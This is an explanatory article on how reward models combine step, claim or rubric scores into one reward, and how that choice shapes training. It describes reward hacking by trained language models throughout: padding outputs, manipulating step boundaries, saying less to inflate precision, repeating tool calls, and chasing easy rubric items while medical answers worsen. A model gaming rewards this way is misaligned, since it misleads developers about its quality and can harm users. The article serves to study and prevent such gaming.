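# How the rule for combining local judgments shapes what a reward model teaches

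## How many local judgments become one reward

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a number, higher for better outputs. Developers use these numbers to train language models and to choose among their outputs. When an output is long, such as a twenty-step proof or a medical answer of several paragraphs, many reward models score its parts and then combine those scores into one number. The formula for combining them is called the aggregation rule. Two developers with the same part scores can rank the outputs differently, and so train different models, only because they chose different rules.

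### How developers use a reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for reward models, also describes rejection sampling, where developers fine-tune a model on the outputs that scored well.

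Reinforcement learning changes the model more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a loop in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The loop repeats over thousands or even millions of batches, so a small quirk in the reward has many chances to shape the model.

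One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores outputs against one another. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When the reward is one number for the whole output, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that output gets the same advantage. If a mostly good answer with one bad passage gets a positive advantage, training reinforces the bad passage too.

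### Why judges score the pieces

A single score gives little information about where an output went wrong. Lambert notes that an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are correct, does not capture errors in the reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) add in *Stop Summation* that one reward at the end of a long response can make learning inefficient, while step scores give denser feedback. Open-ended tasks often have no final answer to check, so a list of narrow criteria gives the judge something to verify.

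Local judgments come in three main kinds:

- **Reasoning steps.** A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *TrajSelector* (2025), a method for best-of-N selection, has a typical pipeline: it splits the reasoning into steps, scores each from 0 to 1, and averages.
- **Sentences or claims.** A judge splits, say, a biography into factual claims and checks them one by one.
- **Rubric criteria.** A rubric is a checklist for the output. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure museum artifacts. It has ten items, among them a hard rule that the response include exactly five artifacts and a softer principle about engaging language.

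Steps, sentences and claims are segments, or pieces of the text. A criterion is a quality that the judge usually looks for across the whole output. The rubric's author fixes the number of criteria, but the policy decides how many steps or claims it writes. Under some rules, the policy can therefore raise its score by padding, or adding easy material.

The judge's verdict still has to become a number. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the judge's log-probability of answering "Yes" to a criterion minus its log-probability of answering "No". A developer can keep this raw difference, cut it at zero to get 0 or 1, or convert it to a probability. From here on, s_i is the local score of segment or criterion i, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and R is the total for an output with n local scores.

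### The rules

| Rule | Total R | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | compensatory |
| Weighted sum | w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n | compensatory |
| Minimum | the lowest s_i | conjunctive |
| Maximum | the highest s_i | disjunctive |
| Product | s_1 × … × s_n | conjunctive, with some compensation |
| Geometric mean | (s_1 × … × s_n)^(1/n) | compensatory, except at zero |
| Learned weighting | a weighted sum whose weights come from data | usually compensatory |

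The terms in the last column come partly from educational testing. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, imagine a test with pass marks of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and a student who scores 20 and 36. Under conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in each subject, the student fails. Under compensatory scoring, the student passes because the six extra points in algebra make up for the six missing in geometry. They think compensatory scoring makes sense in many academic subjects, but not when an English test measures both reading and speaking, since reading well does not make up for being unable to speak.

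A disjunctive rule gives a high combined score if any one local score is high. *Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation* (Ulan, Löwe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of coming home to an open door or a ringing alarm, either of which is enough to suspect a burglary.

*On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms* (2019) gives stricter mathematical definitions. A rule is conjunctive if its total never exceeds the lowest score, disjunctive if its total never falls below the highest, and averaging if its total lies between them. The product is conjunctive by this test, and a single zero makes it zero. When all scores are above zero, though, raising any of them still raises the product, so it allows trade-offs that the minimum does not. Ulan and colleagues class the plain sum as disjunctive, but it ranks outputs with equal numbers of segments exactly as the mean does.

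A learned weighting takes its weights from data instead of from a designer. In the simplest version Ulan and colleagues consider, linear regression finds the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that bring the weighted mean closest to known overall ratings. More complex versions compute new weights for each output.

The clear default for rubrics is a weighted sum, which is how *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the rubric reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes that most research has gone into writing better criteria, while aggregation has barely changed. Fan and colleagues treat the weights and the aggregation method as separate choices, so a developer can pair any set of weights with any way of transforming and combining the scores.

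Practice is much less settled for reasoning steps. Cheng and colleagues describe the minimum as typical for best-of-N. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for PRMs that give real-valued scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which works with models that read images, uses the geometric mean. An early reinforcement learning study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), tried the mean, product, maximum and minimum as separate rewards.

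The choice of rule depends partly on what the step scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds the product and the minimum reasonable when a score is the probability that the step is correct. For PRMs that learn the probability of reaching the right answer from the current step, the last step's score worked better. Using only that score is a weighted sum with all the weight on the last step.

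Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how often changing only the combining rule changes which solution is selected. With one PRM from the Qwen family and fixed pools of 32 candidate solutions per question, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school maths questions and 216 of 500 harder ones. Accuracy hardly changed. Both rules picked correct solutions for 447 of the easier questions, and on the harder set the product did so for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. In most of the disagreements, both chosen solutions had the correct answer, so a developer who checks only final answers could easily miss that changing the rule changes which reasoning is selected.

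### Reading a rule by its marginal effect

The marginal effect of a local score s_i on the reward R is the partial derivative ∂R/∂s_i, the rate at which R changes when that score rises slightly and the others stay fixed. It shows which local improvements increase the reward.

Under the mean, each segment's marginal effect on the reward is 1/n, so a small increase in a terrible passage's score raises the reward exactly as much as an equal increase in a good passage's score. Each segment's effect shrinks as n grows, which causes dilution. Under a weighted sum, the marginal effect is w_i. Under the minimum, it is 1 for the lowest score, if there is no tie, and 0 for the rest. Cheng and colleagues likewise interpret the minimum as meaning that only the worst step determines the response's value. Under the maximum, only the highest score has an effect.

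For the product, the marginal effect is R/s_i, which is the product of all the other scores. For the geometric mean, it is R/(n·s_i). Both formulas divide by s_i, so the weakest segment has the largest effect, but the other segments still affect the reward. This suited *Grounding the Score*, which rescales individual step scores and needed those changes to be able to affect the ranking.

### A running example

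Suppose a policy writes two answers to the same prompt. Answer A has 19 segments that score 0.9 and one harmful segment that scores 0.1. Answer B has 20 segments that all score 0.8. B is a little plainer but contains nothing harmful.

| Rule | Output A | Output B | Higher | Marginal effect of A's harmful segment | Marginal effect of one good segment in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.80 | A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
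| Sum | 17.2 | 16.0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted mean, double weight on the harmful segment's position | 0.824 | 0.800 | A | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | B | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | A | 0 | 1 (upward only) |
| Product | 0.0135 | 0.0115 | A | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Geometric mean | 0.806 | 0.800 | A | 0.403 | 0.045 |

Only the minimum puts B ahead. The weighted mean would also put B ahead if the harmful segment carried more than one eighth of the total weight, which is two and a half times its share under equal weighting. But a designer who fixes the weights in advance does not know where the harmful segment will appear.

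It may be surprising that the product ranks A above B, since people often choose the product to punish single failures. A's harmful segment scores one eighth as much as a segment in B, but each of A's other 19 segments scores 1.125 times as much as its counterpart. Multiplied together, those 19 ratios come to about 9.4, which outweighs the factor of eight. The geometric mean gives the same order because both outputs have 20 segments. When lengths differ, the two rules can disagree, as they did in Zheng's experiment.

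Marginal effects describe small changes to a given output, so they do not by themselves determine which finished output wins in best-of-N. Under the geometric mean, A's harmful segment has nine times the marginal effect of a good one, and A still beats B. For larger changes, it is safer to recompute the total. Raising A's harmful segment from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the mean, while raising the 19 good segments from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.0475. The mean therefore rewards improving the good segments and leaving the harm in place slightly more than fixing the harm.

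If A and B form a GRPO group of two, their mean rewards of 0.86 and 0.80 become advantages of +1 and −1 (using the population standard deviation). Under the minimum, 0.10 and 0.80 become −1 and +1. Under the product, rewards that differ by 0.002 also become +1 and −1. With only two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and leaves only the order. In larger groups, the relative spacing of the rewards also matters. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the size of the gap still affects the advantages.

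### The direction of the scale

Some judges rate harm instead of quality. If h_i = 1 − s_i is the harm score of a segment, then

max(h_1, …, h_n) = 1 − min(s_1, …, s_n)

In the example, A's maximum harm is 0.9 and B's is 0.2. A developer who prefers the output with the lower maximum harm will choose B, as will one who prefers the output with the higher minimum quality, because the two rules are the same. "We take the maximum" can therefore mean that one good segment is enough or that one bad segment is decisive, and readers cannot tell which unless they know whether high scores are good or bad.

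The same relation holds more generally. *On Appropriate Selection of Fuzzy Aggregation Operators in Medical Decision Support System* (2013) gives the formula that turns an OR-type rule into an AND-type rule by subtracting each input from 1, applying the OR-type rule, and subtracting the result from 1. This operation leaves the mean unchanged, so averaging harm still favors A, whose mean harm is 0.14, over B, whose mean harm is 0.20.

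Rubrics often mix criteria that describe merits with criteria that describe faults. Fan and colleagues count a criterion such as "contains harmful content" as satisfied when the correct answer is "No". One rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reproduces instead gives common pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. In a weighted sum, the two approaches can produce the same ranking, since subtracting w·h_i differs from adding w·(1 − h_i) only by a constant. They are not interchangeable under the minimum or maximum, so a developer has to make all the scores point in the same direction first.

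### Combining scores and learning them

Developers use aggregation rules to combine existing local scores, and also to train the local scorer when they have labels only for whole outputs. For example, they may know that a solution ended in a wrong answer but not which step was wrong.

Lambert gives a simple case. The model assigns a raw score z_t to each of the T tokens in an output, and the rule averages them and converts the average to a probability:

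p = σ((z_1 + … + z_T) / T)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training compares p with the label r, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the training signal on each raw score is (r − p)/T. In a wrong solution of 200 tokens, the faulty token and the 199 sound ones get the same downward push, so the model can learn to tell them apart only from differences across many solutions. If the rule took the minimum of the raw scores instead, the whole push would fall on the token with the lowest score, which may not be the faulty one.

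Multiple-instance learning, the field that studies this kind of training, calls the combining rule pooling. The marginal effect still applies, but it now determines which local scores training lowers in response to a negative label, rather than which improvements earn reward. A system can combine scores both in training and in selection. For example, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a step scorer from outcome labels, then multiplies its step scores to choose among sampled solutions. A developer can use different rules for training and selection.

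## Averages and sums

Averaging local judgments makes each failure reduce the reward less as the output gets longer, while summing them can reward length itself.

### Dilution

Suppose an output has n segments. All but one score g, and the last falls short by d, so it scores g − d. The mean is

R = (n·g − d) / n = g − d/n

The shortfall is the same at any length, but its effect on the mean shrinks as n grows. If good segments score 0.9 and one harmful segment scores 0.1, d is 0.8. A developer who accepts any output with a mean of at least 0.85 will accept this one once 0.8/n is no more than 0.05, which happens at 16 segments. The developer would therefore reject a ten-sentence answer containing the harmful sentence (mean 0.82) but accept a fifty-sentence answer containing it (mean 0.884).

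If k of the n segments are harmful, the mean is g − k·d/n, so the threshold limits the share of harmful segments, not their number. Here the limit is one in sixteen, so an output of 160 segments can contain ten harmful ones and still pass.

Dilution also matters in reinforcement learning, which usually has no pass mark. In the fifty-sentence answer, the harmful sentence lowers the average score by only 0.016. The policy can more than offset that by improving the other 49 sentences from 0.90 to 0.92, which raises the average by 0.0196.

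### Padding

If an output has n segments and a mean of R, adding a segment that scores a gives

new mean = R + (a − R) / (n + 1)

Adding a segment raises the mean whenever the segment scores above it, so weak outputs can gain the most from filler. A segment that scores 0.7 raises an average of 0.6 but lowers an average of 0.8. Filler often scores well because a restated premise or an obvious fact contains no error for the judge to find.

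To cancel one failure completely, m added segments must make up the whole shortfall, so m·(a − g) = d and m = d / (a − g). With perfect filler (a = 1) and the numbers above, m is 8. This doesn't depend on the length n, so eight perfect segments offset one harmful segment in an answer of 20 segments or of 200. Getting past a threshold takes fewer additions. The ten-sentence answer reaches 0.85 with two perfect additions, or with six at 0.9.

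Dropping a segment raises the mean whenever that segment scores below it. This is welcome when the segment is harmful, but averaging also rewards the model for dropping a useful, difficult point that scores 0.7 from an answer that averages 0.8.

### Sums and the zero point

Under a sum, an added segment changes the total by exactly its own score, regardless of the rest of the output. If scores run from 0 to 1, no addition can lower the total, so training rewards longer outputs. In the running example, answer A totals 17.2 and answer B totals 16.0. B overtakes A by adding two segments that score 0.8 each. A sum does not dilute a failure, which lowers the total by its full shortfall at any length, but one ordinary extra segment is enough to make up for it.

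Developers can change this by subtracting a constant c from every score:

(s_1 − c) + … + (s_n − c) = n·(mean − c)

Subtracting c from every score makes the sum equal to the length times the average margin over c. A policy whose segments average above c can therefore raise its total by writing more, while one whose segments average below c can raise it by writing less. In the second case, an empty output scores zero, which is higher than the total for anything the policy would normally write. Under the mean, the subtraction leaves the ranking unchanged.

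In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model by averaging its segment scores, then trained a small language model to maximize the sum of those scores. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the language model's answers averaged 2,626 characters with sentence-sized segments, against 2,164 when a single reward covered the whole answer. The longer answers won more comparisons (32.9% against 29.1%), but fewer after the benchmark corrected for length (25.6% against 27.1%).

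Yin and colleagues prefer segments that begin wherever the next token is hard to predict. With these segments, the policy wrote answers of 2,257 characters and had a length-corrected win rate of 31.1%, so summing scores does not have to produce bloated text. That run subtracted the typical score for each position in the answer, so that a typical segment scored zero. Without this normalization, the answers grew to 2,446 characters and the length-corrected win rate fell to 19.6%. In another run, the researchers scored the segments with a reward model trained only on whole answers, and the policy's answers shrank to 691 characters, less than half their length before training. Summing would shorten answers if most segments scored below zero, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

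A model can learn to produce a lot of extra material that brings no reward, as long as there is no penalty for it. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward depended only on how many of the needed calls the model made. The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half were repeats. In 97% of cases it used up its budget of calls without giving an answer. When the reward also included precision, the share of calls that were needed, the model made about three calls per question and always finished.

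### Control of segment boundaries

Many systems split an output at marks that the policy writes. *TrajSelector*, for example, splits reasoning at blank lines. A policy trained on a reward computed from these pieces can raise the reward by moving the marks, without changing its reasoning.

A solution with eight sound steps scored 0.9 and two faulty steps scored 0.1 has a mean of 0.74. If the policy merges the two faulty steps and the judge gives the merged step 0.1, the mean rises to 0.81. If the policy also splits each sound step in two, there are sixteen steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1, and the mean is 0.853. The solution now passes the 0.85 threshold with the same content.

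Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that contains such a mean:

R = 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y

Here k is the number of steps the judge marks correct, and y is its verdict on the whole solution, 0 or 1. The policy learned to inflate the number of steps.

Training can also push a policy toward fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues, whose main finding is that summing step rewards invites reward hacking, compared each step's reward with an average taken over steps. This penalized responses with more steps even when their total rewards were equal, and the policy eventually wrote each response as one very long step. The step count can also change as a side effect. In *ExpRL* (2026), the number of step markers collapsed when training combined step rewards with a length penalty, but stayed varied in a run without the penalty.

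Developers have several ways to limit this:

- **Merging short steps.** Blank lines divide a typical output of one maths model into about 16 steps, but *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) also found outputs with as many as 447 fragments. The remedy there was to set a target number of steps and merge adjacent short ones until the output met it.
- **Merging by verdict.** He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, join consecutive steps that have the same verdict into one unit and reward the unit once. Ten correct steps in a row then earn no more than one. In a solution with a correct final answer, correct units earn +r and incorrect ones −r. Since the two alternate, the raw total can only be −r, 0 or +r, however many steps the policy writes.
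- **Weighting by length.** If each segment counts in proportion to its number of tokens, splitting a segment into parts with the same score changes nothing. Padding still works.

A judge can also divide the finished text, so that the policy doesn't control the markers, but the size of the units still matters. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a reward that included the share of units that were both necessary and correct. The average response length was 4,312 when the units were sentences and 5,775, about a third longer, when the text was divided at line breaks.

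### What averaging gets right

Averaging local scores reduces the effect of a judge's independent errors. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the mean of n scores has an error with standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 0.2 and 16 segments, that comes to 0.05. Averaging does not reduce errors that a judge repeats on every segment, such as a preference for confident wording.

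A single failure lowers the mean by d/n, which shrinks faster than the noise as n grows. The ratio of this effect to the noise is d/(σ·√n). In a 16-segment output, the harmful segment lowers the mean by 0.05, or one standard deviation of the noise. In a 100-segment output, it lowers the mean by 0.008, or 0.4 standard deviations. The mean of a long output therefore measures general quality well but is poor at detecting one bad passage.

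Averaging also gives every segment a training signal, since an improvement to any segment raises the reward. Under the minimum, the reward rises only if the worst segment improves. Equal weights in an average do not guarantee equal influence, because segments whose scores vary more account for more of the differences in reward between outputs.

The mean also keeps the expected penalty proportional to the failure rate. If each segment fails with probability q, the expected mean is g − q·d at any length, so halving the failure rate halves the penalty. With the minimum, halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% reduces the expected penalty only slightly for an output of 50 segments that fail independently, because the share of outputs with at least one failure falls only from 99.5% to 92.3%.

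Whether dilution is a defect depends on the kind of failure. If each error does its own small damage, the mean is a suitable measure, because a 100-claim answer with five errors is as reliable per claim as a 20-claim answer with one. The mean is the wrong measure when a single error can ruin the whole output, as a lethal dose can in a medical answer.

Averaging step scores is safest when the model writing the solutions cannot adapt to it. *TrajSelector* keeps that model frozen and uses the mean only to select among its solutions. On competition mathematics, selecting from 32 solutions this way gave an average accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for taking the most common answer and 46.4% for picking at random. The improvement reflects the quality of the step scorer as well as the averaging rule.

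### Factual precision as an average

Long factual answers are the best-studied case of training and evaluating with an average. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them against Wikipedia. The score is

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

This is a mean in which every local score is 0 or 1 and every claim has equal weight. Min and colleagues scored claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When human annotators judged the claims, the 2023 models scored 42.5% (InstructGPT), 58.3% (ChatGPT) and 71.5% (PerplexityAI, which used web search).

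The formula does not measure how much an answer covers. Min and colleagues warned that a model could score higher by stating fewer facts or by declining to answer, since the average excludes declined prompts. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts. Min and colleagues also found that claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, so stopping sooner would tend to raise the score.

The deletion formula shows why a model can score higher by saying less. Suppose a model could make five claims, with chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 of being true. Stating all five gives an expected precision of 0.77 and 3.85 expected true claims. Stating only the first gives an expected precision of 0.95 but only 0.95 expected true claims. A claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be true than the average of the others. The answer with the highest expected precision is therefore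 the single claim the model is surest of.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw answers shrink in this way in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo-7B with a reward that depended mainly on whether every claim in an answer was supported. The last column below multiplies their claim counts by their accuracies.

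| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| FActScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 |

On every benchmark, accuracy rose but the amount of correct information fell. Wang and colleagues describe the shorter answers as reward hacking. Their reward was all-or-nothing, which favours short answers more strongly than an average does. At 95% accuracy per claim, an answer with 14 claims is entirely correct 49% of the time, compared with 74% for an answer with six. When they instead rewarded the proportion of claims that were supported, claim accuracy was only marginally better.

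They had already penalized thin answers. When they then rewarded answers for having as many claims as the original model's, the answers got longer, but accuracy fell to the lowest of the methods they compared on all three benchmarks.

### Padding with true claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that are certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, note that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral to write biographies full of obvious statements and another to repeat easy facts. Ordinary Mistral biographies had a factual precision of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious statements.

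Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took clean biographies, falsified each supported claim with 50% probability, and appended sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before fact-checking. It gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p estimates how likely the claim is given only trivial statements such as "this person exists", so an obvious claim has a weight near zero. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. With Core, ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, uninformative ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%, and the falsified biographies no longer scored higher than the clean ones. The method depends on a second model to judge which claims follow from which, so that model's errors affect the score.

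Informative, true and unrepeated claims can still be beside the point. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked a model in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and went on to list a large number of correct facts about immigration law. They designed a reward with three terms, where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims:

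R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate compares each model's answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
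|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The row with the best precision has the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the answers in that row contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term to precision alone raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. Adding it to precision and detail at λ = 0.01 brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 7.4 points. A larger weight on detail pushed the win rate below 50% again.

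Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, although Chen and colleagues name loss of detail as a main danger of such rewards. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. The extra 1 in the denominator, which they added to avoid dividing by zero, may partly explain this. With it, an answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5 and an answer consisting of nine scores 0.9, so very short answers lose much of their advantage.

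### Adding recall

A more common remedy is to combine precision with recall, a measure of how much an answer covers. The evaluation method SAFE, from 2024, sets a desired number of supported claims, K. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, and the score F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Below the cap, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2F / (T + K)

Under F1@K, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true exceeds F/(T + K), which is half the current score. If nine of an answer's ten claims are true, another claim must be more than 90% likely to be true to raise the expected score under precision, but only about 12% likely under F1@64. This low threshold encourages detail, but it also rewards guessing in short answers. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stops rising and the threshold returns to the current precision. Chen and colleagues' first term has the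 same form with K equal to 1, apart from the factor of 2.

The choice of K can decide the result. *HalluLens* (2025) reports 2024 figures in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on F1@64 but 66.4 on F1@178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5. *FactAlign* (2024) used K = 100 and added an instruction to every prompt asking for as many details as possible. Chen and colleagues object to a related measure that sets K to the median number of claims in a dataset. They call this constant semi-arbitrary and prefer to report the number of supported claims directly.

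A fixed K also counts all true claims equally, so padding can help a response reach it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures recall against a checklist of facts relevant to the question and adds it to precision in a weighted sum. Irrelevant true claims then don't raise recall, though they can still raise precision.

Ryu and colleagues measure both recall and precision. Recall is the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that the response satisfies. For precision, each criterion has one point of credit, which is divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, and it counts towards precision only if it is both necessary and factually correct. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a point for it, so repetition can leave all of them below the threshold, including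 the first.

Training on rubric coverage alone, an additive reward, cut precision on medical questions from 46.6% to 25.5%. Training on the harmonic mean of precision and recall raised precision to 53.2%, with recall at 32.5%, compared with 35.7% for coverage alone. A judge preferred responses from the model trained on the harmonic mean to the original model's in 68.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on coverage alone.

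Ryu and colleagues also tried the simple average of precision and recall. Precision rose slightly further, to 55.3%, but recall dropped to 26.2%. The average rewards equal gains in precision and recall equally, so the policy can raise its reward by improving whichever is easier. The harmonic mean gives more reward for improving the lower of the two. At a precision of 53.2% and a recall of 32.5%, a small gain in recall raises the reward about 2.7 times as much as an equal gain in precision.

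## What models learn from a weighted sum of checklist verdicts

Under a weighted sum, a policy can learn to satisfy several easy criteria and neglect a difficult one that matters more, because the easy criteria can add enough to the score to make up for missing the difficult one.

### The price of a criterion

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weighted sum of yes/no verdicts by the total weight of the criteria:

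R = (w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight makes rewards comparable across prompts with different rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, avoided pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that misses an essential criterion but satisfies four optional ones can therefore score 0.2 points higher, before the division, than an answer that does the reverse.

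If the policy satisfies criterion i with probability p_i, the marginal effect of p_i on the expected reward is w_i/W, where W is the total weight. This effect is the same whether the criterion is easy or hard, and whatever else the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, both earn the same reward, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning and the model can already write the reminder.

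Sampling also favors easy criteria, because GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. If the policy satisfies a criterion 40% of the time, eight responses include at least one success about 98% of the time. If it satisfies the criterion 2% of the time, they include one only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, all eight responses fail, so the policy learns nothing from that criterion.

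The judge also affects how much each criterion counts. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the difference between the judge's average score when a response satisfies the criterion and its average score when a response does not. With yes/no verdicts from Mistral-7B, this difference averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. A criterion that the judge checks unreliably therefore has less influence than its assigned weight suggests.

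All this describes the reward, not whether training will find the low-effort behavior. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that it does in a simplified case with two equally weighted rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. Suppose a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a hasty one is always short and correct 10% of the time. The careful answer earns 1.01 on average and the hasty one 1.10. If GRPO follows its average update, the policy ends up always giving the hasty answer, even if it starts by giving the careful one nine times as often.

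The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for one success than for none. It does not apply to a strict AND, which gives nothing for a single success. It also does not directly cover real rubrics, which have many criteria with unequal weights. But in experiments, Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse without preventing it.

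### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the argument on medical questions. The researchers trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight responses per prompt. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each. A language model, Doubao-mini, judged every criterion during training.

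They evaluated the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the figure usually reported in published work. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training. These assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

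Averaged over three training runs, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

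The direction of this result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). A judge from the same family as the training judge also measured a loss of appropriateness, but of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. In blind comparisons where the judge saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% of the decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

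### Edits that show what earns reward

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100. The middle column uses the original criteria in groups where every criterion must be met. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites the groups.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Criteria grouped with AND | ProRubric |
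|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases keep the meaning, so score changes of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowers the score by 0.9, so an answer that did both would probably score higher than one that did neither. The needless test doesn't lower the score because no criterion forbids it.

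Deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under any of the three rules, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already fail the group that contains the advice, and a failed group cannot lose more credit. An AND removes the credit for isolated easy items, but it does not by itself ensure a large penalty for a serious omission.

### How ProRubric combines criteria

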